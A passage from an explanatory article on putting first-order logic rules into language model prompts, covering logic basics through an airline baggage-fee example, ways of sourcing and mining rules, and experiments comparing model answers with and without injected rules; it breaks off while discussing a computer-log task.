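# Putting First-Order Logic Rules in Language Model Prompts: How It Works and When It Helps

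## What it means to give a language model logic rules

A large language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and continues it one small piece at a time. People now use these models to decide cases under written rules, such as whether a traveller owes a baggage fee or a customer may return a purchase. One way to do this is *rule injection*, in which the user, or software acting for the user, puts explicit if-then rules about the domain in the prompt for the model to use when it answers. The rules can be written in formal logic or in ordinary sentences translated from it. The question of whether rule injection makes decisions more reliable, or easier for a person to check, has more than one meaning, and a little logic helps to separate them.

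### A baggage policy in symbols and in sentences

First-order logic is a formal language for stating facts and rules about individuals. A *predicate* names a property or relation. For example, Gold(Ana) means that the passenger Ana is a gold member, and Checks(Ana, bag1) means that she checks in bag1. A *variable*, such as p or b, stands for an individual without naming one. *Connectives* combine statements into larger ones: ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then" (implication). *Quantifiers* specify whether a statement applies to all individuals or at least one, with ∀b for "for all b" and ∃b for "there exists a b". The language also allows functions, such as weight(b) for the weight of bag b in kilograms.

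Suppose that an airline has this policy:

| Rule | In symbols | As a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Overweight rule | ∀b (weight(b) > 23 → Overweight(b)) | Any bag that weighs more than 23 kg is overweight. |
| Fee rule | ∀p ∀b (Checks(p, b) ∧ Overweight(b) → OwesFee(p, b)) | Anyone who checks in an overweight bag owes a fee for it. |
| Gold exception | ∀p ∀b (Checks(p, b) ∧ Overweight(b) ∧ Gold(p) → ¬OwesFee(p, b)) | A gold member who checks in an overweight bag owes no fee for it. |

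The conditions to the left of the arrow are the *body* of a rule, and the conclusion to the right is its *head*. The airline is invented, but its policy resembles real ones. Iberia's *Oversize and overweight baggage* lists a fee for bags between 23 and 32 kg but exempts business-class passengers and some elite members. *RuleArena* (2024), which tests how well language models follow real rules, includes airline luggage fees as one of its three subjects.

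Ana is a gold member, and her bag weighs 26 kg. To apply the overweight rule, we replace the variable b with bag1, which is called *instantiation*, and get "if weight(bag1) > 23, then Overweight(bag1)." Since 26 is more than 23, the bag is overweight. This conclusion meets a condition of the fee rule, which yields OwesFee(Ana, bag1). Using one rule's conclusion as a condition of the next is called *multi-hop* reasoning. The gold exception, with the same replacements, yields ¬OwesFee(Ana, bag1), which contradicts the fee rule's conclusion.

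A clerk at the check-in desk would immediately apply the exception and charge Ana nothing. But none of the three formulas states that the exception overrides the rule, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Whoever formalises the policy therefore has to state that priority explicitly.

### Strict rules and rules with exceptions

One fix is to build the exception into the fee rule, which becomes ∀p ∀b (Checks(p, b) ∧ Overweight(b) ∧ ¬Gold(p) → OwesFee(p, b)), or "anyone who checks in an overweight bag and is not a gold member owes a fee for it". This is a *strict* rule, meaning that its head is true whenever its body is true. The new rule doesn't apply to Ana, but the gold exception does, so she owes no fee.

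The repair creates two problems. Every later exemption, such as one for soldiers or medical equipment, must go into the same formula. And charging another passenger, Ben, requires first establishing ¬Gold(Ben), but an airline's records list only its members. Databases usually get around this second problem with the *closed-world assumption*, which treats whatever the record omits as false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) illustrates it with a travel agent who finds no direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk in the database and tells the client that there is none.

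The other repair leaves the fee rule as it was and treats it as a default, a rule that holds unless something overrides it. Classical logic does not allow such rules because it is *monotonic*, meaning that a conclusion that follows from a set of statements still follows when more statements are added. Defaults break this property. Someone who knows only that Ana has checked in a 26 kg bag concludes that she owes a fee, but withdraws that conclusion on learning that she is a gold member. To decide which rule prevails, logicians often use the specificity principle, by which the rule with the more specific body wins. For example, birds usually fly but penguins usually do not, so a penguin presumably does not fly, because penguins are a particular kind of bird. The body of the gold exception contains everything in the body of the fee rule plus one more condition, so the exception wins and Ana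 again owes nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions other tie-breakers, the legal maxims that prefer the later or the higher-ranking law.

Real rule books rely heavily on this second kind of rule and rarely label it. *RuleWeaver* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund policy with three provisions: customers can return items within seven days, they cannot return opened items, and they can still return defective ones. A customer who returns an opened, defective item on day three is due a refund only if the third provision overrides the second, and a reader has to infer that from the word "still".

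### Fixed conditions and variables

The decision about Ana's single bag doesn't need variables. It can be written as O ∧ ¬G → F, where O means "the bag is overweight", G means "the passenger is a gold member" and F means "a fee is due". This is a *propositional* rule, meaning that its conditions are fixed yes/no statements with no internal structure. It is no longer adequate once Ana checks in two bags, or once her companion's bag counts towards her allowance, because the rule must then represent who owns which bag.

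Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, show why policies need variables. Without variables, you can write "If Alice is good, she may play outside" but not "All good children may play outside". They define a policy as a formula of the form ∀x₁ … ∀xₘ (f → (¬)Permitted(t, t′)), where f is any condition, t is a person and t′ is an action. The bracketed ¬ is optional and turns a permission into a prohibition. They keep the facts of the case, which they call the environment, separate from the rules. The same division is useful in a prompt, where Ana's membership and the weight of her bag are facts and the three formulas are policy.

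Much of the work that claims to use first-order rules uses far less than this notation allows. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe the rules in *RuAG*, a system that mines rules from data and adds them to prompts, as first-order. For most tasks, however, the system turns each example into a row of yes/no features and searches for combinations that go with a given label. One rule it found in computer logs is "E11, E28 → abnormal", with a confidence of 0.96, meaning that a log in which events E11 and E28 occur in sequence very probably records a fault. The rule can be read as applying to every log, so calling it first-order is not exactly wrong, but it does not relate one individual to another. Another *RuAG* rule, "head_of_gov → citizen_of", used to extract facts from documents, comes closer because it implicitly relates a person to a country. Simple rules can still be enough in practice,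 since Halpern and Weissman could write every policy they had collected from libraries and government databases with "for all" alone, even where the English seemed to call for "there exists".

The prompt does not always contain the logical notation. Zhang and colleagues translate their rules into sentences before adding them to the prompt, reasoning that sentences suit a model trained largely on ordinary language. Others keep the symbols, as in the system described in *LOGicalThought* (2025), which places a formal logic program in the model's context, including overriding rules and their priorities. "The model used first-order rules" can therefore mean that it worked from formulas or from English sentences derived from formulas.

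### What the model does with a rule

A typical rule-injection prompt contains an instruction ("decide the case by the following rules"), the rules, the facts of the case and a question. The model processes this prompt like any other text. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes the process. A neural network turns the text so far into a probability distribution over the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The software draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, until it draws a stop token. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different answers, and neither is guaranteed to be correct. The gold exception adds a few dozen tokens to the prompt. They change the probabilities, presumably in favour of "no fee", but nothing forces the program to compare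 26 with 23 or to block an answer that contradicts the rules.

A language model given logic rules does more than match words. *A Implies B* (2024) examines how three fairly small models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, solve a problem consisting of two rules such as "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", three facts, and a question about C. The researchers replaced the internal signals of individual components with signals recorded on an altered prompt, such as one that asked about E instead, and measured how much the answer changed. They found four important groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. One group locates the relevant rule, another moves its content to where the answer begins, a third processes the facts, and a fourth picks the answer. This procedure, learned in training, resembles applying a rule, but it is not fully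 reliable. The same models wrote the correct proof and answer only 70% to 86% of the time, on a problem that a schoolchild can do.

Larger and newer models do better, but they still aren't guaranteed to answer correctly. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote millions of odd rules, such as one by which entering a forest sets a creature on fire, so that a model could not answer from general knowledge. When the prompt held only the rules that a question required, three models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, gave exactly the right answer in 74% to 90% of cases on average. Randomness in choosing tokens doesn't fully explain the errors. In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had their models always choose the most probable token, then made logic problems gradually more complex, with more connectives, deeper nesting and longer chains of steps.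 Accuracy held steady over some ranges of complexity and dropped abruptly in others, eventually falling to the level of guessing.

The odd rules of Yu and colleagues guard against another problem, one that fully affects the baggage example. Suppose the model correctly answers that Ana owes nothing. The answer alone does not show whether the model applied the gold exception or relied on its *prior*, which is what it already expects from training before it processes the prompt. Plenty of text about airlines mentions free baggage for elite members, so the prior could produce the same answer.

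A *solver*, by contrast, is a program that mechanically derives the consequences of formal rules and facts. It looks for individuals that satisfy the body of a rule, adds the head as a new fact and repeats. From the strict version of the policy and the three facts about Ana, a solver derives ¬OwesFee(Ana, bag1) on every run. Its list of steps is also a *warrant* for the decision, since it records which rules the solver used, which conditions were met and on what evidence. A language model can also write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, called a *chain of thought*, but it generates that text by the same process of prediction as the answer, and nothing in that process ensures that the answer follows from the reasoning.

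The solver's guarantee also has limits. A solver cannot process "my case is about 26 kilos and I have the gold card" until someone turns the message into facts, and if the weight is mistyped, it will derive the wrong fee every time. The rules must also be written in a restricted language. Halpern and Weissman prove that in unrestricted first-order logic, no procedure can settle every question of the form "do these policies permit this action?", so they define a narrower language in which such questions can be answered quickly.

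### Why rules might help all the same

Although a model may ignore or misapply rules in a prompt, the most obvious reason to include them is that they supply facts the model lacks. A model can't work out an airline's 23 kg limit by reasoning if the airline does not appear in its training data. It also can't tell from general knowledge that E11 followed by E28 indicates a problem in a particular computer system when nothing in the wording of the log suggests a fault.

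Rules also condense many examples into a short prompt. An airline could instead paste a thousand past fee decisions into the prompt and leave the model to find the pattern, but the prompt would be very long and the model might find the wrong pattern. In the document task, Zhang and colleagues reduced 700 training documents to about twenty rules. Condensing examples this way loses detail, and a rule with a confidence of 0.96 will be wrong about some of the cases it covers.

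Finally, a rule names the conditions to check. In one case from RuAG, the model extracted from a document that Ariel Sharon was Israel's head of government but left out that he was an Israeli citizen. The model surely had the information that heads of government are citizens of their countries, but the added rule made citizenship something to look for. An explicit list of conditions may also help human readers, who can go through them one by one and see where a decision went wrong. Listing conditions works best when they are matters of record, like the weight of a bag. If the condition is that a message "intends to cause harm", most of the difficulty is in judging whether it is met, and the rule helps little with that.

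### Three comparisons behind one question

Whether rules help depends on what they are compared with. One option is to compare them with *no domain knowledge*. The model decides Ana's case once with the airline's rules in the prompt (a rule-grounded answer) and once without them (an ungrounded answer). If the model does better with the rules, the information was useful and the model managed to use it. This gives no reason to credit the logical form, since the text of the airline's brochure might have helped just as much.

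To learn whether the logical form contributes anything, one has to compare the rules with the same knowledge in another form. This could mean comparing formulas with sentences, or comparing either of them with the original brochure or a set of worked examples. Yu and colleagues supply their rules both as formulas and as sentences, which makes part of this comparison possible. Keeping the knowledge the same is hard because sentences can be ambiguous. Halpern and Weissman discuss the policy "only librarians may edit the on-line catalog", which could mean that librarians are permitted to edit it or merely that everyone else is forbidden to. Whoever translates the sentence into a formula must choose one reading. If a model then does better with the formula, the notation may have helped, or the translator may have helped by removing the ambiguity.

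The remaining comparison is between rules in the prompt and *the same rules run by other software*. Only the program applying the rules is meant to change, so a difference in results helps show whether a language model should apply rules at all or should, for example, only extract the facts for a solver, as Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) propose in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*. Even this comparison rarely isolates that one change. In their experiments, the solver ran a formal translation of each policy while the competing prompts contained the policy in prose, so the form of the rules changed along with the program that applied them.

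## Where the rules come from and how they are chosen

If the airline has a written policy, the rules in the prompt come from that document or from the people who wrote it. If it has none, a language model can propose rules from what it learned in training, or a program can search past decisions for patterns. Each source has a typical error. A formula can misstate the written policy, a rule proposed by a model can be plausible but false, and a pattern in past decisions can be a coincidence.

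### Rules from experts and documents

A published policy already states the rule, so the remaining work is to write it formally without changing its meaning. In *Integrating Expert Knowledge into Logical Programs via LLMs*, Górski, Wysocki and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this with engineering limits. They gave six open models descriptions of a vehicle's normal operation, such as running between 2 and 10 hours a day, and asked for Python functions that check whether a set of readings is normal. Each prompt contained two to twelve limits. They then ran the functions on readings inside and outside each limit.

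Between 97% and 100% of the outputs were valid Python, but many encoded the wrong rule. Llama3-70B got 99% of the prompts right and Mixtral-8x7B got 19%. In a second task, the conditions related two quantities, such as the loads on the first and second axles. Llama3-70B scored 96% on this task and Mistral-7B scored 6%. Sending the error messages back to the models raised scores on the second task by at most three percentage points. On the simple limits, one model, Qwen2-7B, improved much more, from 37% to 78%, almost entirely after receiving messages about code that crashed.

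Some of these failures may be clerical. Górski and colleagues report that models often reversed the order of a function's arguments, for example by writing X2 ≤ X1 in place of X1 ≥ X2. The two inequalities are equivalent, so the function presumably failed because the test then passed in the two loads in the wrong order. This mistake would do no harm in a prompt, because a reader would understand from either version that one load may not exceed the other.

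The six models date from 2023 and 2024, and more recent systems add checks around the model. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into rules for blocking an AI agent's actions. Software applies the finished rules, but extracting them from the text is the same first step as for a prompt. The language model extracted 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy, of which 10 were kept, and 53 from a retailer's policy, of which 5 were kept. The compiler found structural defects in 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. In an earlier version, which let the model phrase rules freely, some rules came out reversed and blocked the case that the policy permits. This error disappeared once the model was restricted to a fixed list of predicates. However, the compiler examines rules one at a time, so two rules can each pass and still deadlock because one forbids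 the action that the other requires first.

A rule can also be well formed but too broad. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) checks for such errors by translating each extracted rule back into a sentence and comparing that sentence with the original. The researchers planted 120 rules that covered more than their original sentences did, such as a whole patient record instead of one item in it. The check caught 109 of them and wrongly flagged 2.3% of 610 correct rules. Back-translation can't help when the original sentence has two readings, like Halpern and Weissman's policy about librarians and the catalogue, because either formula translates back into a plausible sentence. The pipeline in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) produced rules close to those that people wrote, but the paper still names ambiguous wording as a cause of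 incomplete and incorrect rules.

### Rules a model already knows

Where no document exists, the cheapest source is the model itself. An early large attempt is ULogic, a bank of 14,647 everyday rules that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe in *Can LLMs Reason with Rules?* and built mainly to test how well models grasp such rules. They paired general categories such as "person" and "food", asked GPT-4 for a predicate that could connect them, and then asked for conditions under which it would hold. One result, in the notation of the baggage rules, is:

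∀p ∀f ∀s (Allergic(p, s) ∧ Contains(f, s) → CannotEat(p, f))

In words, a person who is allergic to a substance cannot eat food that contains it. This is a proper first-order rule because the variable s links the person's allergy to the contents of the food. GPT-4 then criticised its own rules, and three human annotators judged the ones that remained. Wang and colleagues kept a rule only if all three accepted it.

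That gave nearly 8,000 basic rules. The other 6,680 came from chaining, in which the researchers replaced a condition of one rule with the body of another rule that implies it, up to three times. They did not check the longer rules separately because they reasoned that a chain of correct rules is itself correct. This is true of strict rules, but everyday rules tend to have exceptions. If four rules in a chain each hold in 95% of cases and their exceptions are independent, the whole chain holds in only about 81%.

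Human annotators are expensive, and they can't judge rules for a field they don't know. Zhu, Xue and colleagues instead used labelled questions to screen rules in *Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (2023). In their method, Hypotheses-to-Theories, the model solves training questions and states each rule as it uses it, such as how to combine two family relations or add two digits in base 16. Software counts how often each rule appears and how often the final answer is right when it does. Rules that meet a minimum on both measures go into a library, which the researchers add to the prompt for new questions.

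The approach suited the models of the time, whose errors came largely from incorrect rules. In a manual analysis, incorrect rules accounted for 65% of the chain-of-thought errors on family relations and 81% of those in base-16 addition. With the library, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 50.6% to 64.3% on the family puzzles and from 57.4% to 78.4% on addition in unusual bases. The counting is crude, though, because a question may take several rules, and a wrong answer caused by one of them counts against them all. A correct rule that often appears with an incorrect one therefore scores poorly. The library also can't contain a rule that the model never stated. Zhu and colleagues say that the method works only if the model can already answer at least about 20% of the training questions correctly.

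### Searching past decisions

RuAG, the system that produced the rule about events E11 and E28, searches the data directly and uses the language model only to set up the search. Zhang and colleagues first divide numerical data, such as weights, into ranges that separate the labels well, so that every feature becomes a yes/no condition. The label becomes the head of each rule, and the conditions are candidates for the body.

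The language model then edits this list. It removes features that it classifies as irrelevant, which in the document task were 15% of the relation types. It can also suggest more heads. In one task, a game, two players called Alice and Bob must step on coloured blocks in a certain order to reach a treasure. Besides rules about winning, the model suggested looking for rules about reaching the yellow, purple and sky-blue blocks, which are intermediate steps. These edits depend on the model's prior, and no later step can restore a feature that the model wrongly removes.

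To compare candidate rules, the search needs a score. *Precision* is the share of the cases a rule fires on in which its conclusion is right, and *coverage* is the share of all cases on which it fires. Suppose that an airline has lost its policy but kept 1,000 past decisions about bags. All numbers in this table are invented:

| Candidate body for "owes a fee" | Fires on | Fee charged | Precision | Coverage |
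|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 23 kg | 200 | 156 | 156/200 = 78% | 20% |
| Over 23 kg, not a gold member | 160 | 152 | 152/160 = 95% | 16% |
| Over 23 kg, not a gold member, flies on a Tuesday in March | 8 | 8 | 8/8 = 100% | 0.8% |

The second rule is the one to keep. The third has perfect precision, but on only eight cases, where it is easy to be right by luck.

With 50 conditions and at most five in a body, there are about 2.4 million possible bodies. RuAG therefore samples them using *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search starts from an empty body and adds one condition at a time. When it reaches a partial rule it has not tried before, it completes the rule with random conditions, measures the completed rule's precision and records that score for every step on the path. Each such round is called an episode, and over many episodes the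 search builds up an average score for each partial rule.

At each step the search must decide whether to add a condition that has done well or one that it has barely tried. It picks the condition j with the highest value of

UCT_j = X̄_j + C √(2 ln N_C / N_j)

where X̄_j is the average precision after adding condition j, N_j is how often the search has added it, N_C is how often the search has visited the partial rule it is extending, and C is a constant that the user sets. The square root is a bonus for neglected options, which shrinks as N_j grows.

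In an invented example, the search has visited the partial rule "over 23 kg" 50 times. It has added "not a gold member" 40 times, with an average of 0.90, and "flies on a Tuesday" 10 times, with an average of 0.80. With C = 0.5, the first option scores 0.90 + 0.5 √(2 ln 50 / 40) ≈ 1.12 and the second 0.80 + 0.5 √(2 ln 50 / 10) ≈ 1.24, so the search tries the Tuesday condition again despite its lower average. If ten more tries leave that average at 0.80, the scores become 1.126 and 1.120, and the search returns to gold membership. With C = 0.1, it would have chosen gold membership from the start, at 0.94 against 0.89.

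The search stops extending a rule when its precision passes a threshold or its body reaches a maximum length. In a task on detecting abuse of customer accounts, those limits were a precision of 0.85 and a length of five conditions. Zhang and colleagues then discard rules with low precision or very low coverage. Among the rest, if one rule's body contains all of another's conditions and more, they keep whichever has the higher precision. The coverage filter has to come before this comparison. Otherwise, in the invented example, the Tuesday rule would be kept over the sensible one, because its precision is 100% against 95%.

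The last step turns the rules into sentences. The sentence for E11 and E28 includes the rule's confidence, but the sentences for the document rules don't, even though some of those rules are far from certain. The rule that the head of a country's agency is a citizen of that country had a precision of 64%. The prompt states it in the same plain "if … then" form as the rule that a player of a team is a member of that team, which was right every time, so the wording doesn't show the model which rule is more reliable.

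### More search and noisier data

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of episodes to see how much searching was worthwhile. For two tasks they report how many rules the search found and what share of them was correct:

| Episodes | Document rules found | Correct | Game rules found | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 100% | 14 | 100% |
| 200 | 20 | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| 500 | 21 | 100% | 21 | 100% |
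| 1,000 | 23 | 95.65% | 23 | 91.30% |

These percentages evidently count rules, not cases, since 95.65% is 22 out of 23. Doubling the search from 500 to 1,000 episodes added one correct rule and one false one for the documents, and two false ones for the game. We would expect this when a search scores rules on the same data it searches, because good rules turn up early and a longer search gives bad rules more chances to fit by accident. For the computer logs, Zhang and colleagues instead report detection results. The share of faults found rose from 49% at 50 episodes to 84% at 500 and then stayed there.

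They also varied the quality of the game data, which came from a scripted player that made the best move with probability p and a random move otherwise. At p = 0.7 the search found 21 rules, all correct. At p = 0.5 it found 35, of which 88% were correct, and at p = 0.2 it found 25, of which 80% were. More random play lowered the share of correct rules, but p = 0.5 produced the most correct rules, about 31, perhaps because a player who sometimes moves randomly gets into situations that a good player avoids. Someone who plans to filter out the incorrect rules carefully might therefore prefer the p = 0.5 data.

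A search like this starts over for every data set. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents a neural network that avoids this. The network is trained on millions of artificial formulas, then takes labelled data and directly outputs a rule made of "and", "or" and "not".

### Letting a regression weigh the rules

RuAG can only combine conditions recorded in the data, and a table has no column for whether a headline is surprising or a message sounds authentic. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) handles such conditions by writing rules in ordinary language and having a language model judge them case by case. Its tasks are binary questions about texts, such as whether a review is fake or which of two tweets people shared more.

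The model first proposes five rules from 20 random training examples. It then applies every rule to every training example separately, scoring +1 if the rule supports "yes", −1 if it supports "no" and 0 if it does not apply. Rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the examples are discarded. This threshold is much stricter than RuAG's, and it would exclude a rule for a rare exemption, however precise.

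A *logistic regression* then learns how much each remaining rule should count. It computes the probability of "yes" as

p = σ(b + β₁z₁ + … + β_m z_m), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

where z₁ to z_m are the verdicts, the βs are the weights and b is a constant. The fitting procedure minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(α Σ|β_j| + (1−α)/2 Σβ_j²). The first part of the penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful rules to exactly zero, which removes them. The second part keeps the other weights small and stable. Precision scores each rule on its own, whereas the regression considers them together, so two rules that say nearly the same thing do not both get full credit.

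Next, the software finds the 20 training examples on which the predicted probability was furthest from the truth. The model receives these examples with the current rules and revises the rules or adds new ones. If there are then more than ten rules, the software keeps the ten that do best on separate validation data. The cycle repeats until the results stop improving. Because the model has to judge each rule on each example, the process used an average of about 12 million tokens per task.

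In the tweet task, the first round produced the rule that people more often share tweets that convey novelty or urgency. The regression set its weight to zero. Two rounds later, the largest weights belonged to a rule about an authentic personal voice (0.223) and one about clarity (0.178). Both rules are weak. If both favour the second tweet, and we ignore the constant and the other rules, the probability that people shared it more is σ(0.401), or about 60%. If they disagree, the probability is 51% for the tweet that the voice rule favours. The penalty partly explains why the weights are small, but nobody could have written such a tendency as a strict rule. The fitted regression can also decide new cases without any rules in a prompt. It then serves as a *combiner*, a statistical model that turns the verdicts of several rules into one decision.

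RLIE and RuAG both check rules against the whole training set, and separate evidence suggests that this matters. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) presents CLIPPER, in which a model sees at most 100 examples when it proposes a rule. Giving the model statistics computed on all the data substantially improved the results. On one set of tasks, the underlying model, a version of Gemini, estimated such statistics less accurately as its sample grew, so showing it more examples could not replace computing the statistics. Even with small samples, CLIPPER made fewer errors than several classical rule learners. The researchers attribute this, at least for text, to the model's knowledge of language.

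Once the counts exist, someone still has to choose a threshold for keeping a rule. *RuleChef* (2026) lists patterns that a model wrote for finding names, dates and institutions in text. A pattern for dates was right in 95% of its 362 matches, and one for specific institutions was right in 47% of its 30 matches. The paper proposes showing the model the false matches of weak rules so that it can repair them. In *Data Quality Rule Generation with LLMs* (2026), where the rules detect faulty entries in tables, the rules with perfect precision were enough to find at least half of the faulty rows in four of five data sets. A lower threshold found considerably more in some of the data sets but also produced false alarms.

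### Does the model find the true rule?

A rule can fit every example and still be wrong. To measure how often this happens, researchers need test cases built from rules they made up. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses an experiment in which people learn an invented word, such as "wudsy", from labelled shapes. The hidden rule might be "circle or blue", or "the same colour as another object in the set". GPT-4 saw 25 sets with about 75 objects in all, and before each set it had to state the rule and label the new objects.

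GPT-4's final rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of 34 propositional rules. A *Bayesian learner*, a program that generates rules from built-in logical operators and scores them by probability, achieved 82.4%. Another 78 rules required first-order logic, because whether an object fit the rule depended on the other objects in its set. GPT-4 found none of these, and the Bayesian learner found 22.7%. GPT-4 tended to combine features of the objects it had seen. When the true rule was "the same colour as another object", its final rule selected large circles, medium triangles and small circles that are not green, which matched 39% of the labels.

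Yet on the propositional rules GPT-4 labelled 93% of the later objects correctly. Correct labels are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the rule, which matters if the rule will go into a prompt and be applied to cases unlike the examples. The comparison with the Bayesian learner is somewhat unfair, because the learner's designers gave it the right operators and had fitted it to human answers in the same experiment. GPT-4 is also an old model now.

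Tests in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical rules and facts, allow a stricter check because a computer can run the proposed rules. *SLR* (2025), a method for generating such tests, states the usual criterion. Given background facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, a proposed set of rules H solves the task if B and H together imply everything in E⁺ and nothing in E⁻.

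*Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (Gandarela de Souza, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) tested GPT-4o and several older or smaller models on such tasks. After each attempt, the model received its scores and the examples it had got wrong, for up to four rounds. GPT-4o was competitive with Popper, a leading program that searches for rules systematically, especially when the data was noisy. But the language models found long chains, in which each relation leads to the next, harder than more complicated rule structures. Results also depended heavily on clean data. On one class of rules, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positive examples found, fell from 0.75 to 0.22 as the noise setting rose from 0.1 to 0.3. The researchers raised the share of missing data at the same time, so noise alone may not explain the fall. All of GPT-4o's errors were in logic rather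 than syntax, much as with the engineering limits.

The latest models do better than those results. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, gave 30 standard tasks to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT 5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, again with feedback from Prolog. All three solved every task, in an average of 1.4 to 1.7 rounds. Popper also solved all 30 and was faster, taking 82 seconds per task while the models took 334 to 1,632.

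A model might succeed at this by recognising the predicate names, since the rule that defines "grandparent" in terms of "parent" is in many textbooks. OpenAI's o3 relied on names in at least one test in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026), where it failed to find the rule for odd numbers when the predicates had random names but found it when given the real ones. To check for this, Benterki and colleagues repeated their 30 tasks with names like p1 and p2. The three newer models again solved them all, although they now needed 1.9 to 2.6 rounds.

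The data in these tasks contained no errors, unlike an airline's records. Even so, a rule can pass the test without being the true one. One task, about which variables in a computer program can point to which others, came with no negative examples. Gemini wrote the textbook rules in one attempt. Popper's answer relied on coincidences in the data and would fail on larger programs. GPT 5.4 Pro, asked to shorten a correct solution, produced an incorrect one that still passed. A policy team that mines only cases in which a fee was charged would have the same problem, because nothing in its data would contradict the rule "everyone owes a fee".

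### Supplying all the rules or only some

Whoever builds the prompt must decide whether to include the whole rule set. In RuAG, this depends on how long a prompt the model can handle. For the computer logs, software compares each log with the rule base and adds only the matching rules, along with their confidence. RLIE keeps at most ten rules, so there is little need to select among them.

If the prompt includes every rule, the model has to find the ones that apply to the case, a step called *rule localization*. Zhu and colleagues observed that even GPT-4 had difficulty with this when their rule library was large and unstructured. They arranged the rules in a hierarchy of labelled groups, so that the model could name the group it needed before looking for the rule. They also used only tasks that about 500 rules could cover. Newer models can take in far longer prompts, but experiments are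 needed to show whether they stay accurate as the number of rules grows.

Letting software select the rules keeps the prompt short, but the software can make mistakes that the model can't correct. The log rules are easy to match because their conditions are events that appear in the log. Ana's case is harder because it is multi-hop. The fee rule requires that the bag be overweight, a fact that has to be derived first by applying the overweight rule. A selector that compares rules only with the given facts would miss the fee rule. To find it, the selector would have to derive conclusions and match again, which is part of a solver's work.

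A selector that looks for similar wording can miss exceptions. If Ana asks what a 26 kg bag will cost and doesn't mention her status, the selector may well return the overweight rule and the fee rule but not the gold exception. The model then applies both rules correctly and charges her, even if the airline's records list her as a gold member. Selecting each rule together with its exceptions and the rules that supply its conditions is safer, though it makes the prompt longer.

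## Experiments that compare answers with and without rules

The most direct experiment on rule injection gives a model the same cases twice, once with the rules in the prompt and once without. Zhang and colleagues did this with RuAG, using versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from June 2023. They also tried chain of thought without rules. The rules helped both models on all three public tasks:

| Task and measure | Model | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | With rules |
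|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in documents (F1) | GPT-3.5 | 18.9% | 19.9% | 26.6% |
| | GPT-4 | 46.9% | 48.1% | 60.4% |
| Faults in computer logs (F1) | GPT-3.5 | 48.4% | 73.2% | 91.4% |
| | GPT-4 | 60.1% | 76.1% | 92.6% |
| Cooperative game (games won) | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 45% |
| | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Chain of thought alone helped much less than rules did. It added about one point in the document task and nothing in the game, although in the logs it produced half the gain that GPT-4 got from rules. In the document task, the rule prompt also told the model to think step by step, so the fairer comparison is between chain of thought alone (48.1%) and the rule prompt (60.4%).

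The rules were learned from 700 documents, about 16,000 log sequences and 1,000 games, but neither prompt without rules included any of this training data. The experiment therefore compares giving the model rules with giving it no domain knowledge, and what the rules added differs from task to task.

### What the rules told GPT-4

In the game, Alice and Bob have 50 steps to reach a treasure on a grid of 13 by 9 blocks. Each can see only the eight surrounding blocks, and the route that works first leads away from the treasure. Many of the mined rules are directions for this particular grid. According to one, if Bob is five blocks below the treasure, in the same column, and moves down, he will stand on the yellow block. A player without a map has to discover this by exploring, so it isn't surprising that the plain model never won.

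Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the training data in other forms, including examples of good games, examples of good and bad games together, retrieved records, and rules that a language model had written from the data. GPT-4 won no games with any of them. These baselines could draw on the same 1,000 games as the mined rules, so comparing the mined rules with them gives better evidence that condensing the data into rules matters than comparing the mined rules with the plain prompt. The results don't show how much of the benefit came from expressing the data as rules and how much came from the search, which processed every game while a prompt could hold only a few.

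Each method played 30 episodes of the game. GPT-4 won 21 with mined rules and 27 with hand-written ones, which suggests the search missed something useful. Two conventional programs that learned from the same 1,000 games, without any language model, won about 17 and 19. GPT-4's lead of two to four games over them with mined rules could easily be luck.

In the document task, the rules helped GPT-4 find more relations but did not make the ones it listed more accurate. It found 53% of the true relations with the rules, up from about 35% without them (calculated from the reported F1 and precision). Its precision was just under 70% either way. We would expect this pattern from rules like the one that adds citizenship for a head of government.

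Some of these additions, such as the rule that a team's players are its members, have little to do with knowledge of the world. A plain model that lists a footballer only as a player surely has the information that players are members, but it hasn't learned that this benchmark requires both labels. A rule can thus raise the score by giving the model the annotators' standard for a complete answer. That helps someone who needs answers in a fixed format, but it doesn't improve reasoning. The gain over rules from Hypotheses-to-Theories, the method by Zhu and colleagues that also uses training data, was smaller, from 52.6% to 60.4%.

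### Would the matched rule have been enough?

The log task gave the model even more help, because every prompt came close to giving GPT-4 the answer. Software matched rules to each log, and the prompt included the matching rule and its confidence. If no rule matched, the prompt stated that the log showed no known abnormal pattern. The prompt also described this guidance as "very reliable" and instructed GPT-4 to trust it unless the log contained more direct evidence to the contrary, such as an error message.

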